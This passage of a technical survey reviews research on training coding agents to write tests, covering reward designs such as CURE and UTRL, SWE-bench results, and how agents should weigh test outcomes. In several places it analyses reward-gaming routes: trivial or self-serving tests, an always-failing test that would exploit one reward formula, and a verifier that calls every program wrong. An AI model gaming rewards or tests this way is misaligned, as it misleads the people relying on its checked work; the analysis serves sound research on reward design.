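This training takes a lot of compute. Each step used 128 attempts, and the scaffold could run each test on ten versions of the project, for a total of up to 1,280 test runs. Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026), in *RM -RF*, trained a model to predict from the code alone whether a new test would run correctly, raise coverage and catch more planted faults. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.69 out of 1. That may be good enough to filter out weak tests with little compute,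 but if the predictions were used as a reward, the test writer could learn to exploit their errors.

### Poor tests lowered the success rate

On SWE-bench Verified, the share of valid tests, meaning tests that fail on the original code and pass on the human fix, rose from 22.2% before training to 39.6% after imitation and 62.2% after reinforcement learning. Tao and colleagues then measured how tests from different sources affected repair:

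| Source of the test | Valid tests | Issues resolved, untrained repair agent | Issues resolved, trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained Qwen | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained Qwen | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| The benchmark's fail-to-pass tests | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Tests from the untrained model lowered the untrained repair agent's success rate by 3.9 percentage points, or about 20 of the 500 issues. The loss must come from tests that rejected correct patches and led the agent to break them. Tests that were too lenient can't have caused it, because the scaffold submits the first patch if it passes. The model's tests presumably also prompted some useful repairs, but the agent broke more patches than it fixed.

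This may be one reason why asking agents for more tests has made little difference to their success. If an agent writes some tests that expose its mistakes and others that require the wrong behaviour, the effects can cancel out.

### How much the trained tests added

With both agents trained, the system resolved 72.6% of issues, 11.4 points more than the untrained repair agent without tests. Most of that gain came from training the repair agent, which resolved 68.3% on its own. Tests from the trained test writer added the other 4.3 points, or roughly 21 issues.

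The comparison doesn't give both systems equal computation. The full system ran a test agent for up to 60 turns per issue and gave the repair agent extra turns whenever its patch failed. In the 120 runs that went on to revision, the repair agent used 13 more turns on average. The repair agent working alone had no test agent and got no extra turns. Some of the 4.3 points may therefore come from a second try, which raised success in Zhang and colleagues' experiment even without test feedback. A fairer comparison would give the lone repair agent the same extra turns.

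Extra computation can't be the whole explanation, however, because tests from the untrained model also triggered revisions but lowered the success rate. With the trained repair agent, replacing those tests with ones from the trained model raised the success rate by 8.0 points. Test quality evidently mattered, though how much is uncertain. The test agent also wrote only one set of tests per issue, which all three repair runs reused, so the averages don't show how much another set would have changed the results.

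The gain was much smaller on a harder benchmark. When GPT-5.6 Sol did both jobs without special training, its tests raised success from 81.5% to 85.7% on SWE-bench Verified but only from 61.6% to 62.3% on SWE-bench Pro. Pro's own fail-to-pass tests raised success to 73.4%, so better tests could have helped far more. A typical Pro issue has three fail-to-pass tests, compared with one in Verified. Tao and colleagues suggest that the test agent, which aims at a single behaviour, left other required behaviours unchecked. If so, writing a separate test for each requirement should help, though they haven't tried this.

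Training on Python also carried over unevenly to other languages. The agent wrote valid tests for 66.7% of Rust tasks and 58.3% of C++ tasks, but only 26.1% of C tasks and 2.4% of Java tasks.

Even a "valid" test may be less reliable than the name suggests, because an issue can have several correct fixes and the validity check uses only one. *TestPrism* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected five correct and five wrong programs for each of 300 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1, the best agent tested, wrote tests that failed on the original code and passed one reference solution in 59.67% of tasks. Only 28.00% of its test sets also accepted every other correct program and rejected every wrong one. The 62.2% for ExecCritic's trained test agent probably overstates its reliability too, although its training reward penalises tests that reject other correct patches.

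### CURE and the problem of trivial tests

An earlier method, CURE, trained one model on coding and testing together. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had the model write 16 solutions and 16 tests for each programming problem, then ran every solution on every test. The problem's reference tests determined which solutions were correct. CURE therefore doesn't need a correct program to learn from, but it still depends on reference tests, as the survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out.

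CURE's tests are meant to pick out a correct solution from several candidates by counting how many tests each one passes. A good set of tests gives correct solutions a large lead over wrong ones. The average lead per test is:

μ = p_u(1 − p₀₁) − (1 − p_u)p₀₀

The symbols have these meanings:

- μ is the expected number of extra passes that a correct solution gets from each test.
- p_u is the probability that a generated test is correct.
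- p₀₁ is the probability that a wrong solution passes a correct test.
- p₀₀ is the probability that a wrong solution passes a wrong test.

The formula assumes that a correct solution passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. If 80% of tests are correct, and wrong solutions pass 40% of the correct tests and 10% of the wrong ones, then:

μ = 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.46

Over 16 tests, a correct solution would lead by about seven passes. If every test is correct but so easy that wrong solutions pass 95% of them, μ is only 0.05 and the expected lead is less than one pass.

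With enough independent tests, a correct solution almost always wins as long as μ is above zero. If the model misreads the task in the same way when writing tests and solutions, μ can fall below zero because its wrong solutions pass its wrong tests. For example, if only 40% of tests are correct, and wrong solutions pass 40% of the correct tests and 70% of the wrong ones, μ is (0.4 × 0.6) − (0.6 × 0.7) = −0.18. More tests of this kind then make the system more likely to choose a wrong solution.

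Training needs a separate reward for each test, so CURE estimates each test's contribution from its results on the 16 solutions. If a test passes every correct solution, its reward is the number of wrong solutions it rejects. If it fails even one correct solution, its reward is minus the number of wrong solutions it passes.

Suppose the model writes eight versions of `average`, five of them correct. One wrong version returns 0 for an empty list, another still crashes on it, and the third handles empty lists properly but returns the median of other lists. This table compares CURE's reward with a simpler one that gives 1 point to any test that passes all the correct solutions:

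| Test | Passes all correct versions | Wrong versions rejected | Simple reward | CURE reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `assert average([5]) == 5` | yes | 0 of 3 | 1 | 0 |
| `assert average([1, 2, 6]) == 3` | yes | 1 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| `assert average([]) is None` | yes | 2 of 3 | 1 | 2 |
| `assert average([]) == 0` | no | 2 of 3 | 0 | −1 |

The simple reward gives the useless test in the top row as much credit as the best one. Over time it even favours useless tests, because the model is less likely to make a mistake in an easy test than in a demanding one. CURE's reward gives an easy test no credit unless it catches a wrong solution.

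Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 100 steps with each reward. With the simple reward, wrong solutions passed 42.2% of correct tests and 14.7% of wrong ones. CURE's reward lowered these rates to 36.5% and 9.1%. The improvement is modest, and many correct tests were still too weak to catch a given wrong solution.

In the main experiments, with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, CURE raised the share of correct tests by an average of 37.8 percentage points. The share of problems solved rose by 5.3 points when the model wrote a single solution, and by 9.0 points when the tests were used to choose among 16. Training the model only to write code didn't make its tests more accurate. That result supports the idea that a model needs a direct reward for testing, at least on short problems where it doesn't run tests while it works.

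### Training the tester and coder against each other

*Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) replaced CURE's single model with two competing models, a coder and a tester. Its method, UTRL, rewards the tester for catching mistakes in the coder's solutions, and the coder for passing the tester's tests. It needs one correct solution per problem but no reference tests.

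The tester writes a set of tests, and the training program discards any that the correct solution fails. The main reward is the share of the coder's solutions that fail at least one remaining test. For example, if three of the tester's five tests remain and four of the coder's six solutions fail at least one of them, this reward is 4/6, or about 0.67.

A second reward encourages correct expected values:

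validity reward = correct tests / max(tests written, minimum number)

Without the minimum, a tester could write one trivial test and get a perfect score of 1. With a minimum of ten, the same tester would get only 1/10. The tester's total reward is a weighted average of the two parts.

Lee and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, and used its tests to choose among 32 solutions to each of 945 competition problems. A slightly larger model wrote the solutions, about 8% of which were correct without any selection:

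| Source of the tests | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-4B trained to imitate reference tests | 11.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-4B trained with UTRL | 14.9% |
| Reference tests | 20.3% |

UTRL also did better than CURE in the researchers' own comparison, solving 14.1% of the problems compared with CURE's 9.7% when both methods started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. Training against UTRL's tests also improved the coder, which then solved 15.3% of problems in one attempt, almost as many as the 15.9% it solved after training on reference tests.

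The competition soon stopped producing notable gains. After the coder improved, the tester's main reward dropped from 0.626 to 0.375, because the remaining mistakes were harder to find. A second round of training raised it to 0.447, and a third brought no notable gain. Lee and colleagues think a larger tester could keep improving for longer. *ATGen* (2025) uses a separate model to keep supplying difficult buggy programs.

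A tester could also learn to catch only the typical mistakes of the coding model it trains with. *LLM-Based Test Generation* therefore recommends evaluating a trained tester on new problems and on code from other model families. Lee and colleagues tried their tester on solutions from GPT-4o as well as Qwen models, and found it still helped.

Researchers disagree about whether the tester should see the code. In CURE and UTRL, it sees only the problem. In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) also show it the coder's solution so it can target specific weaknesses. They warn against doing this when one model is trained for both jobs, because it could earn rewards by writing easy tests for its own code. With separate models and opposing rewards, the tester isn't rewarded for helping the coder. Hiding the code from their smallest tester lowered the coder's average score from 57.0% to 55.0%.

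This seems to contradict Konstantinou and colleagues, who found that seeing faulty code makes tests worse. But Code-A1's training program runs a correct solution and replaces any wrong expected value with the right one, so the coder never receives the tester's wrong values. An agent fixing a real bug has no correct solution to consult. It may be reasonable to let a tester read the patch when choosing inputs if it takes the expected results from the issue, but none of these experiments tested this.

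### Using a test writer without training one

Most development teams can't train their own models, but they can still give test writing to a separate agent that hasn't seen the patch. Without special training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote more valid tests than the much smaller Qwen model did after training. A more structured workflow can also help. *ReProAgent* (2026) describes an agent that locates the bug, analyses its cause, plans a test and then writes it. The agent reproduced 70.30% of the bugs in one benchmark. On another, a repair agent resolved 153 issues with its tests, up from 143 without them.

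Bad tests can do harm, so it makes sense to measure a test writer before connecting it to a repair loop. A team could take 30 bugs it has already fixed, give the test writer only each original report and the code and history from before the fix, and count how many of its tests fail on that code and pass on the fixed version. In ExecCritic, a test writer whose tests were valid 22% of the time did harm, while one at 62% helped. The break-even point may differ for other models and projects, but 30 bugs are enough to distinguish a 22% rate from a 62% rate.

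## Training one agent to repair and test

Tao and colleagues trained separate agents for repair and testing. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, trained one agent to write both the patch and the test that checks it. This brings back the risk that the agent misreads the issue and makes the same mistake in both. To counter it, they ran each test on patches known to be wrong and rewarded the agent when the test rejected them. On 270 issues held out of training, the share the agent resolved in one attempt rose from 31.9% to 43.0%.

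### Rechecking a patch without new evidence

Before training anything, Mohsin and colleagues compared several ways of giving an agent more chances to solve the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The agent used Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small model, in mini-SWE-agent.

| Method | Issues resolved, of 500 | Agent steps |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 189 (37.8%) | 41,332 |
| Repeated self-checking | 184 (36.8%) | 189,371 |
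| Eight samples | 234 (46.8%) | 275,943 |
| Search guided by tests run with and without the patch | 264 (52.8%) | 132,697 |

In the self-checking runs, the agent submitted a patch and then audited it up to three times. Between 78% and 85% of the audits changed no code. The method took more than four times as many steps as a single attempt. It also resolved five fewer issues, though that difference could be due to chance.

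The prompt was more thorough than most users would write, so vague instructions didn't cause the problem. The prompt told the agent to assume that the patch was wrong, work out the expected result from the issue alone, write a script to check it, and go through a long list of edge cases.

The agent could often produce a correct patch but not recognize it. When Mohsin and colleagues ran the agent on each issue under eight different sets of instructions, one of them strict TDD, at least one of the eight patches was correct for 305 issues (61.0%). Reaching that score in practice would require knowing which patch to choose.

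### Running a test with and without the patch

The best method in the table runs the agent's own reproduction test twice, once on the patched code and once with the patch removed. You can do the same by hand:

```
git diff -- stats.py > fix.patch    # save the fix
pytest test_new.py                  # should pass
git apply -R fix.patch              # remove the fix
pytest test_new.py                  # should fail
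git apply fix.patch                 # put it back
```

If the test passes with the patch and fails without it, the patch changed the behaviour that the test measures. If the test passes both times, as `test_three_numbers` would, it doesn't detect the bug. The comparison can't reveal a mistake when the test and the patch are based on the same misreading, such as when the test is `assert average([]) == 0` and the patch returns 0.

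The scaffold turned the comparison into a score and used it to direct the search:

| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Passes with the patch, fails without it, existing tests still pass, and the test runs the changed lines | 1.2 |
| Passes with the patch and fails without it, but one of the other two checks is missing | 1.0 |
| Passes with the patch, but the run without it gives no clear result | 0.3 |
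| Passes both times, or gives no usable result | 0 |

The scaffold stopped searching once it got a score of at least 1.0. If the test passed both times, it dropped that location in the code and tried another. It tried up to eight combinations of location and repair approach per issue, and never used the benchmark's hidden tests to make these decisions.

The second test run accounted for most of the improvement. Without it, the search resolved 47.4% of issues, barely more than eight plain samples did. Turning off early stopping left the number of resolved issues unchanged but raised the steps per resolved issue from 503 to 728. These steps count the agent's actions but not the time spent running tests, so early stopping may save less overall.

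### Learning from examples

Mohsin and colleagues then trained the model to do more of this itself. They took 5,061 examples from the earlier runs on 230 of the issues and fine-tuned the model to imitate them, giving some examples more weight:

weight = quality × (1 + novelty) × (1 + 0.5 × [1 − min(1, steps/120)])

- Quality is 1.0 if the hidden tests confirmed the patch and the search had either selected it or scored it at least 1.0. It is 0.6 if only one kind of evidence was strong, 0.25 for a weaker positive sign, and 0 otherwise.
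- Novelty is higher for runs that explored usefully, such as those that recovered after the search had ruled out a location.
- The last factor favours short runs. It falls from 1.5 towards 1.0 as a run approaches 120 steps, and stays there.

A confirmed 60-step run with a novelty of 0.6 gets a weight of 1.0 × 1.6 × 1.25 = 2.0. A 150-step run with a quality of 0.6 and no novelty gets a weight of 0.6. Some examples passed only the agent's own test, so the training data could include wrong patches.

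This stage raised pass@1 from 31.9% to 35.2%, but it hardly changed how the agent tested. Both before and after, the agent ran tests in 92.1% of runs, and its median test contained no assertions. It did edit more places, averaging 1.98 different locations over eight attempts instead of 1.41.

Imitation can improve tests when the examples are chosen for that purpose. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, started with a similar-sized Qwen model trained on repair runs and added to its training runs in which another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote tests. They selected one set of runs whose tests failed on the original code and passed on the human fix, and another whose tests were good at accepting a range of correct patches and rejecting wrong ones.

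| Training examples | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | SWE-bench Verified resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair runs only | 20.8% | 25.3% | 67.5% |
| Plus tests chosen on the human fix | 59.0% | 44.0% | 69.5% |
| Plus tests chosen on many patches | 64.4% | 50.3% | 70.2% |
| Twice as many of the latter | 72.1% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

The first two columns start low partly because a test that can't run neither accepts nor rejects anything. Most of the improvement came from adding test-writing examples, however they were chosen. Choosing them by their results on many patches gave better scores on every measure, but Lu and colleagues didn't check whether this difference could be due to chance. All three enlarged sets also gave the model more training than the repair runs alone, so the extra training may explain some of the gain in repair.

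### A reward for rejecting wrong patches

In the second stage, Mohsin and colleagues trained the agent with reinforcement learning on the same 230 issues. The agent attempted each issue six times, producing a patch and a test each time. The scaffold then made eight faulty variants of each patch, some with fixed rules and others with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. A variant might shift a boundary, change a value or reverse a condition.

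The scaffold ran the hidden tests on the variants and discarded any that passed. It added wrong patches from the agent's other attempts at the issue, then ran the agent's test on the whole collection. A wrong patch counted as caught only if an assertion failed, so a crash didn't count. The agent could see which variants its test had missed and revise its work up to three times, but it never saw the hidden tests.

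The reward for an attempt has four parts:

reward = 3.0 × correct + 1.0 × verification + 0.4 × edit + 0.2 × process

verification = caught/tried + bonus + agreement

- Correct is 1 if the patch passes the hidden tests and 0 otherwise.
- Caught/tried is the share of the wrong patches that the test catches.
- Bonus is 0.5 if the test catches all of them and 0 otherwise.
- Agreement is −0.5 if the test accepts the agent's own patch when it is wrong, −0.25 if it rejects the patch when it is correct, and 0 if its verdict is right.
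- Edit, from 0 to 1, credits a plausible location that differs from those in the other attempts.
- Process, from 0 to 1, credits reproducing the bug before editing.

The edit and process parts count only if the patch is correct or the verification score is above zero.

Suppose an attempt produces a correct patch, and its test accepts the patch and catches all five wrong variants. Leaving out the two small parts, the reward is:

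3.0 + (5/5 + 0.5 + 0) = 4.5

Now suppose the patch is wrong. The test catches four of five variants but accepts the patch:

0 + (4/5 + 0 − 0.5) = 0.3

The small parts can add up to 0.6 in either case. Here are the same two attempts beside three others:

| Patch | Wrong variants caught | Test's verdict on the patch | Reward | Reward from hidden tests alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 of 5 | accepts | 4.5 | 1 |
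| Correct | 0 of 5 | accepts | 3.0 | 1 |
| Wrong | 4 of 5 | rejects | 0.8 | 0 |
| Wrong | 4 of 5 | accepts | 0.3 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0 of 5 | accepts | −0.5 | 0 |

The fuller reward distinguishes between the two correct attempts and among the three wrong ones, which the hidden tests alone do not. It also prioritizes repair over testing, because a correct patch earns at least 2.75 from the four parts and a wrong one can earn at most 2.1.

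However, the formula would reward a test that runs the changed lines and then always fails. Such a test would catch every wrong variant. On a correct patch, its verification score would be 1 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 1.25, well above the 0.8 for a legitimate test that catches four of five wrong variants. On a wrong patch, it would get the full 1.5. The penalty for rejecting a correct patch should discourage such tests, but it looks too small. The agent didn't exploit this, since its tests accepted more correct patches after training than before.

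### Giving credit to individual assertions

Mohsin and colleagues ran each assertion separately and recorded which variants it caught, so that training could favour the most useful assertions. They assigned one unit of credit to each caught variant, adjusted it for the kind of fault, and divided it equally among the assertions that caught that variant.

Suppose a test of `average` has three assertions and faces five faulty variants of equal weight:

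| Faulty variant | `average([]) is None` | `average([1, 2, 6]) == 3` | `average([2, 4, 6]) == 4` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns 0 for an empty list | 1 | – | – |
| Returns the median | – | 1 | – |
| Multiplies instead of dividing | – | ½ | ½ |
| Divides by one too many | – | ½ | ½ |
| Leaves the first number out of the sum | – | ½ | ½ |
| **Total** | **1** | **2.5** | **1.5** |
| **Share of the credit** | **20%** | **50%** | **30%** |

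The middle assertion gets the most credit because it alone catches the median. Adding `average([4, 8, 12]) == 8` would catch only the three arithmetic faults, which two other assertions already catch. The total credit would still be five units, so padding a test with similar assertions only divides the same credit among more of them.

Training then reinforces the text of each assertion according to its share:

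advantage for an assertion = attempt's advantage × (1 + β × share)

β sets the size of the extra credit. For example, if β = 1 and an attempt's advantage is +1, the three assertions get +1.2, +1.5 and +1.3, and everything else the agent wrote gets +1. The extra credit applies only if the attempt did better than the group average and either its patch was correct or its test caught every wrong patch.

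The agent's performance depended on how credit was divided among the assertions. Trained with the full method, it resolved 43.0% of the held-out issues at the first attempt. Dividing the same credit equally gave 41.5%, and assigning it at random gave 40.0%. Counting crashes as catches lowered the figure to 39.6%.

### Results on 270 issues

Neither training stage used these 270 issues. To compare the tests fairly, Mohsin and colleagues also ran every version's tests on the same set of correct and wrong patches.

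| | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved in one attempt (pass@1) | 31.9% | 35.2% | 43.0% |
| At least one of eight correct (pass@8) | 46.7% | 51.1% | 60.7% |
| Resolved by the patch chosen from eight | 33.5% | 38.5% | 50.5% |
| Wrong patches rejected | 70.0% | 73.0% | 87.4% |
| Correct patches accepted | 68.0% | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| Precision of the test | 23.5% | 26.8% | 41.7% |
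| Assertions in the median test | 0 | 0 | 11 |

Precision is the share of accepted patches that are correct. A test can reject 87.4% of wrong patches and still have a precision of 41.7% if only about one patch in ten in the collection was correct, because the wrong patches it accepts can then outnumber the correct ones. In a collection that was half correct, the same test would have a precision of about 86%.

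Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct patches alone raised pass@1 to 39.6%, an increase more than half as large as the full method's in this stage. The tests improved less. Their rejection rate rose from 73.0% to 78.0%, about a third of the full method's gain, and their precision rose by 1.7 points, compared with 14.9 for the full method. This supports the earlier explanation that a reward for the patch teaches testing only indirectly. The full method's pass@1 was 3.4 points higher, a difference of nine issues, so chance could account for some of it.

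Better tests did help repair, though. When Mohsin and colleagues kept the untrained model's patches but had the trained model write the tests, the share of issues resolved rose from 31.9% to 36.5%. Using the trained model only for patches raised it to 38.5%. Together, these two gains almost exactly equal the gain from using the trained model for both.

Reinforcement learning also helped more after imitation, adding 7.8 points compared with 4.0 when it started from the untrained model. Mohsin and colleagues attribute this to the model having learned to try a wider range of patches, which made the rewards within each group of attempts more varied.

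The faulty variants used in training had to be hard to catch. When fixed rules produced them all, the agent's tests eventually caught every variant in training but only 66% of fresh variants. When Claude Opus 4.8 produced them, the tests caught every variant on 88% of the training issues and 85% of fresh issues.

### Transfer and limits

The trained agent's tests worked less well on faults unlike those in training. They rejected 91.0% of faults made by rules used in training, but 74.0% of wrong patches that other systems wrote while trying to fix the issue. The lower figure is the better guide to real use, and it is still an improvement on the 62.0% rejected after imitation training alone.

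On other benchmarks, pass@1 changed as follows:

| | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-PolyBench | 20.4% | 24.2% | 31.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 2.3% | 15.7% | 20.2% |
| DeepSWE | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The jump on SWE-bench Pro may have little to do with testing. Reinforcement learning without imitation raised the score by almost the same amount, to 15.5%, so either kind of training seems to have fixed a basic problem, possibly formatting and context-length errors. These errors affected 39.4% of the untrained model's runs on that benchmark and 25.7% of its runs after imitation training.

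DeepSWE's tasks require adding large new features to existing projects, and better testing isn't enough for an agent that can't write them. The model completed none of the 113 tasks, even with eight attempts. After imitation, it passed at least one fail-to-pass test in 21 tasks, up from 17.

All 270 held-out issues were among the 500 that the researchers had analysed when designing the method, so some of their choices may suit those issues particularly well. The gain was about as large in projects excluded from the training (7.8 points) as in those included (7.7), which is reassuring, but the model may have seen all of these public projects before this training began.

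The method also improved models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, but nobody has published a similar experiment on a frontier model. Frontier models may have less to gain from learning to write assertions than from learning not to require behavior that the issue doesn't specify. In Lu and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.6% of wrong patches but accepted only 50.2% of correct ones. One of its tests for Caddy, a web server, rejected a correct patch for not producing an error when a setting was empty, although the issue didn't specify one.

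Mohsin and colleagues tried a version of their method that takes credit away from an assertion when it rejects a correct patch. The share of correct alternative patches accepted rose from 78.0% to 84.0%, with no loss in repair. They didn't test this version on the other benchmarks.

### Rewarding the act of testing or the quality of the test

Other training methods from 2026 reward different things. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li et al., 2026) rewarded MiMo-V2.5 only for passing hidden tests. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) added a small bonus or penalty for how well a Qwen model had gone about a failed attempt. The model judged this itself by comparing pairs of attempts.

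| | Reward | Comparison | Change in testing | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Hidden tests | Early and late in training | Different checks after the last edit: 2.03 → 2.53 | DeepSWE: 10.0% → 21.7% |
| Wu and colleagues | Hidden tests and conduct | Hidden tests alone | Rate of testing after an edit: 0.301 → 0.311 | SWE-bench Verified: 31.0% → 33.2% |
| Mohsin and colleagues | Hidden tests and wrong patches caught | Hidden tests alone | Wrong patches rejected: 78.0% → 87.4% | SWE-bench Verified: 39.6% → 43.0% |

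Ye and colleagues' result shows that a model can learn to check its work more without being directly rewarded for it. Among attempts at the same task and stage of training, those in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks succeeded 4.2 percentage points more often. Rewarding the patch should encourage testing when attempts with checks succeed more often, as they did here, though the checks may not have caused the difference.

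Training can also change the type of check an agent uses. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model. The reward was the share of hidden checks passed, or zero if the patch broke existing behaviour. Success on DeepSWE rose from 31.0% to 43.4%. The researchers, who work at the company that built the training tasks, then compared logs from before and after training.

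Both versions tested often, but they chose different cases. One task required default values to work in both anonymous and named functions. The original model handled only anonymous functions and tested only those. The trained model started with the named example from the request, then tried several variations. In another task, which required a Zstandard decompressor, the trained model wrote its own compressor to produce test data, although that check would miss a misreading shared by the two programs. Mehta and colleagues focused on tasks that only the trained model had solved, so these cases don't show how common the change was.

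Wu and colleagues' bonus barely changed how much the agent tested, so something else probably caused the gain in success. But their main experiment wasn't a fair trial of rewarding tests, because it compared only failed attempts, mostly on whether the agent had searched in the right place, gathered useful evidence and made plausible edits. Verifying the result was a criterion for successful attempts, which received no bonus.

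Rewarding an agent for a correct verdict can make testing unnecessary. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes training a model to judge whether programs are correct, using a training set in which 85% of the programs are wrong. A model rewarded only for its verdict can do well on this set by calling every program wrong without running any of them. The reward for a correct rejection is therefore small unless the model also supplies an input on which the program demonstrably fails.

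Reproducing the bug is a better target than just running a test, but it can encourage an agent to stop too soon. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) reports that mini-SWE-agent resolved fewer issues when its usual reproduction step was replaced with any of three more advanced generators of reproduction tests. In some cases the agent had a valid test, wrote a partial fix that passed it, and left the rest of the issue unsolved.

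Several teams have therefore started rewarding tests for distinguishing between programs. *Ockhamareto* (2026) gives each test credit for the extra planted faults it catches, and *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) scores a test by which of several candidate programs pass it. None of these experiments isolates the effect of a bonus simply for running tests. But such a bonus would have done little to improve Mohsin and colleagues' untrained model, which already ran tests in 92.1% of its attempts, though those tests typically asserted nothing.

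## Deciding from test results whether to revise, stop or submit

After each test run, an agent has to revise its patch, test it further or submit it. The simplest rule is to revise after a failure and submit after a pass. This rule works well only if the test is usually right, and the tests agents write are often wrong.

### How much a pass or a failure shows

A patch can be right or wrong, and a test can pass or fail it. Suppose that 60% of an agent's patches are right, and that its test passes 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. These numbers are invented. Out of 100 patches, the four cases are:

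| Invented example | Test passes | Test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Right patch | 54 (safe to submit) | 6 (false alarm) |
| Wrong patch | 16 (false acceptance) | 24 (a chance to repair) |

Of the 70 patches that pass, 54 are right. Bayes' rule gives the same answer directly:

chance right after a pass = (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4) ≈ 77%

A passing test raises confidence that the patch is correct from 60% to 77%. If a better test passes only 10% of wrong patches, four of the 58 patches that pass are wrong, and confidence rises to about 93%.

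Adding more tests is a less reliable way to raise confidence. A second test with the same error rates as the first raises it to 88% if the two tests' errors are independent, but then 19% of correct patches fail at least one test. If both tests are based on the same misreading, they pass the same wrong patches and confidence stays at 77%.

The chance that a passing patch is right also depends on the share of patches that were right before testing, as the precision of Mohsin and colleagues' tests did. If only 10% of patches are right, a patch that passes even the better test has only a 50% chance of being right. *CVeDRL* (2026), which applies Bayes' rule to generated tests, relates the chance of accepting a wrong program to coverage, because a test can catch a wrong program only if it runs one of the faulty paths.

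Measured results are closer to 77% than to 93%. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) graded intermediate patches from about 6,000 runs of eight open models on SWE-bench Verified tasks. When an agent's test run passed, the patch failed the hidden tests about 30% of the time. The review *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) lists two similar results. Among first patches that passed generated tests, 50 of 229 (22%) failed the hidden evaluation in one case and 58 of 176 (33%) in the other.

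Which tests the model ran made some difference. When Qwen3.6-27B's first passing run included the file or module that held the hidden tests, 72% of its patches were right, compared with 60% when it ran only other project tests or its own script.

A failure can be surprisingly weak evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests, as noted earlier, rejected 88.6% of wrong patches but accepted only 50.2% of right ones. In the same benchmark, Lu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8's tests rejected 74.1% and accepted 76.5%. If 60% of patches are right and every test run gives a clear result, these rates imply:

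| | Right after a pass | Wrong after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol's tests | 87% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8's tests | 82% | 68% |

The stricter tests are slightly better for deciding what to submit, but when one of them fails, the patch and the test are about equally likely to be at fault. An agent that revises after every such failure will often change code that already works. The real rates may be somewhat better, because Lu and colleagues left out the easiest tasks and judged patches by the official tests, which can reject valid alternatives.

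### Work after the patch is already right

In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) measured how long agents keep working after they have solved an issue. The researchers saved the patch after every step and later graded each distinct version with the hidden tests, without showing the agents the results. The study covered five models and three benchmarks. Its core settings used two open models, Qwen3-Coder and Laguna-XS.2, on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-bench Multilingual, which includes nine programming languages.

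| | Qwen3-Coder, Verified | Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | Laguna-XS.2, Verified | Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues solved | 43.8% | 22.3% | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| First edit right, in runs that reached a right patch | 82% | 66% | 70% | 48% |
| Median share of steps after the first right patch, in solved runs | 35% | 37% | 60% | 54% |
| Right patch broken for good, in runs that reached one | 1% | 8% | 5% | 8% |

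Across all settings, the first edit was correct in 38% to 82% of the runs that ever reached a correct patch. Newer commercial models also kept working after they had a correct patch. Claude Haiku 5.5 typically had one by step 9 and continued for another 10 steps.

Agents spent 48% to 63% of the later steps on verification, such as running tests or writing new ones, and another 15% to 29% on reading and searching the project. In most settings, they spent only 2% to 6% on further edits to the source. Because of those edits, 1% to 8% of the runs that had reached a correct patch ended with a wrong one.

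The agent can't see the hidden tests, so it doesn't know when its patch has become right. The measure starts counting only at that point, when by definition nothing the agent does can improve its score. It leaves out every check that exposed an error and led to the right patch, so it doesn't show that the checks were wasted.

The first-edit figures also exclude runs that never reached a correct patch. Combining the table's rows suggests that the first edit was correct in about 36% of all Qwen3-Coder runs on Verified and 25% of all Laguna-XS.2 runs on Multilingual. Submitting the first edit would therefore have cut Laguna's success rate on Multilingual from 48% to about 25%.

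Even so, agents rarely fix a wrong patch after a test passes. Yang and colleagues found that, among mini-SWE-agent runs with a passing test, 25% to 34% had a wrong patch at that point, and only 2% to 6% had a wrong patch that the agent later fixed.

### When one more test is worth its cost

Another test helps if the patch is wrong, the test reveals the error and the agent repairs it. It does harm if the patch is right, the test fails anyway and the agent breaks the patch in response. The change in the chance of success is:

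gain = (wrong × revealed × repaired) − (right × false alarm × damaged)

Each word stands for a probability. The test is worth running if the gain times the value of a right patch is more than the test costs. In the three invented cases below, a right patch is worth $50, the test fails 5% of right patches, and the agent breaks the patch after 20% of those false alarms.

| Invented example | First test of a small fix | Similar test after the first passes | Test of an earlier requirement in a long feature |
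|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the code is wrong | 20% | 5% | 50% |
| Chance the test reveals it | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Chance the agent repairs it | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Gain in success, in percentage points | 12.0 | −0.55 | 8.5 |
| Cost of testing | $0.10 | $0.10 | $2.00 |
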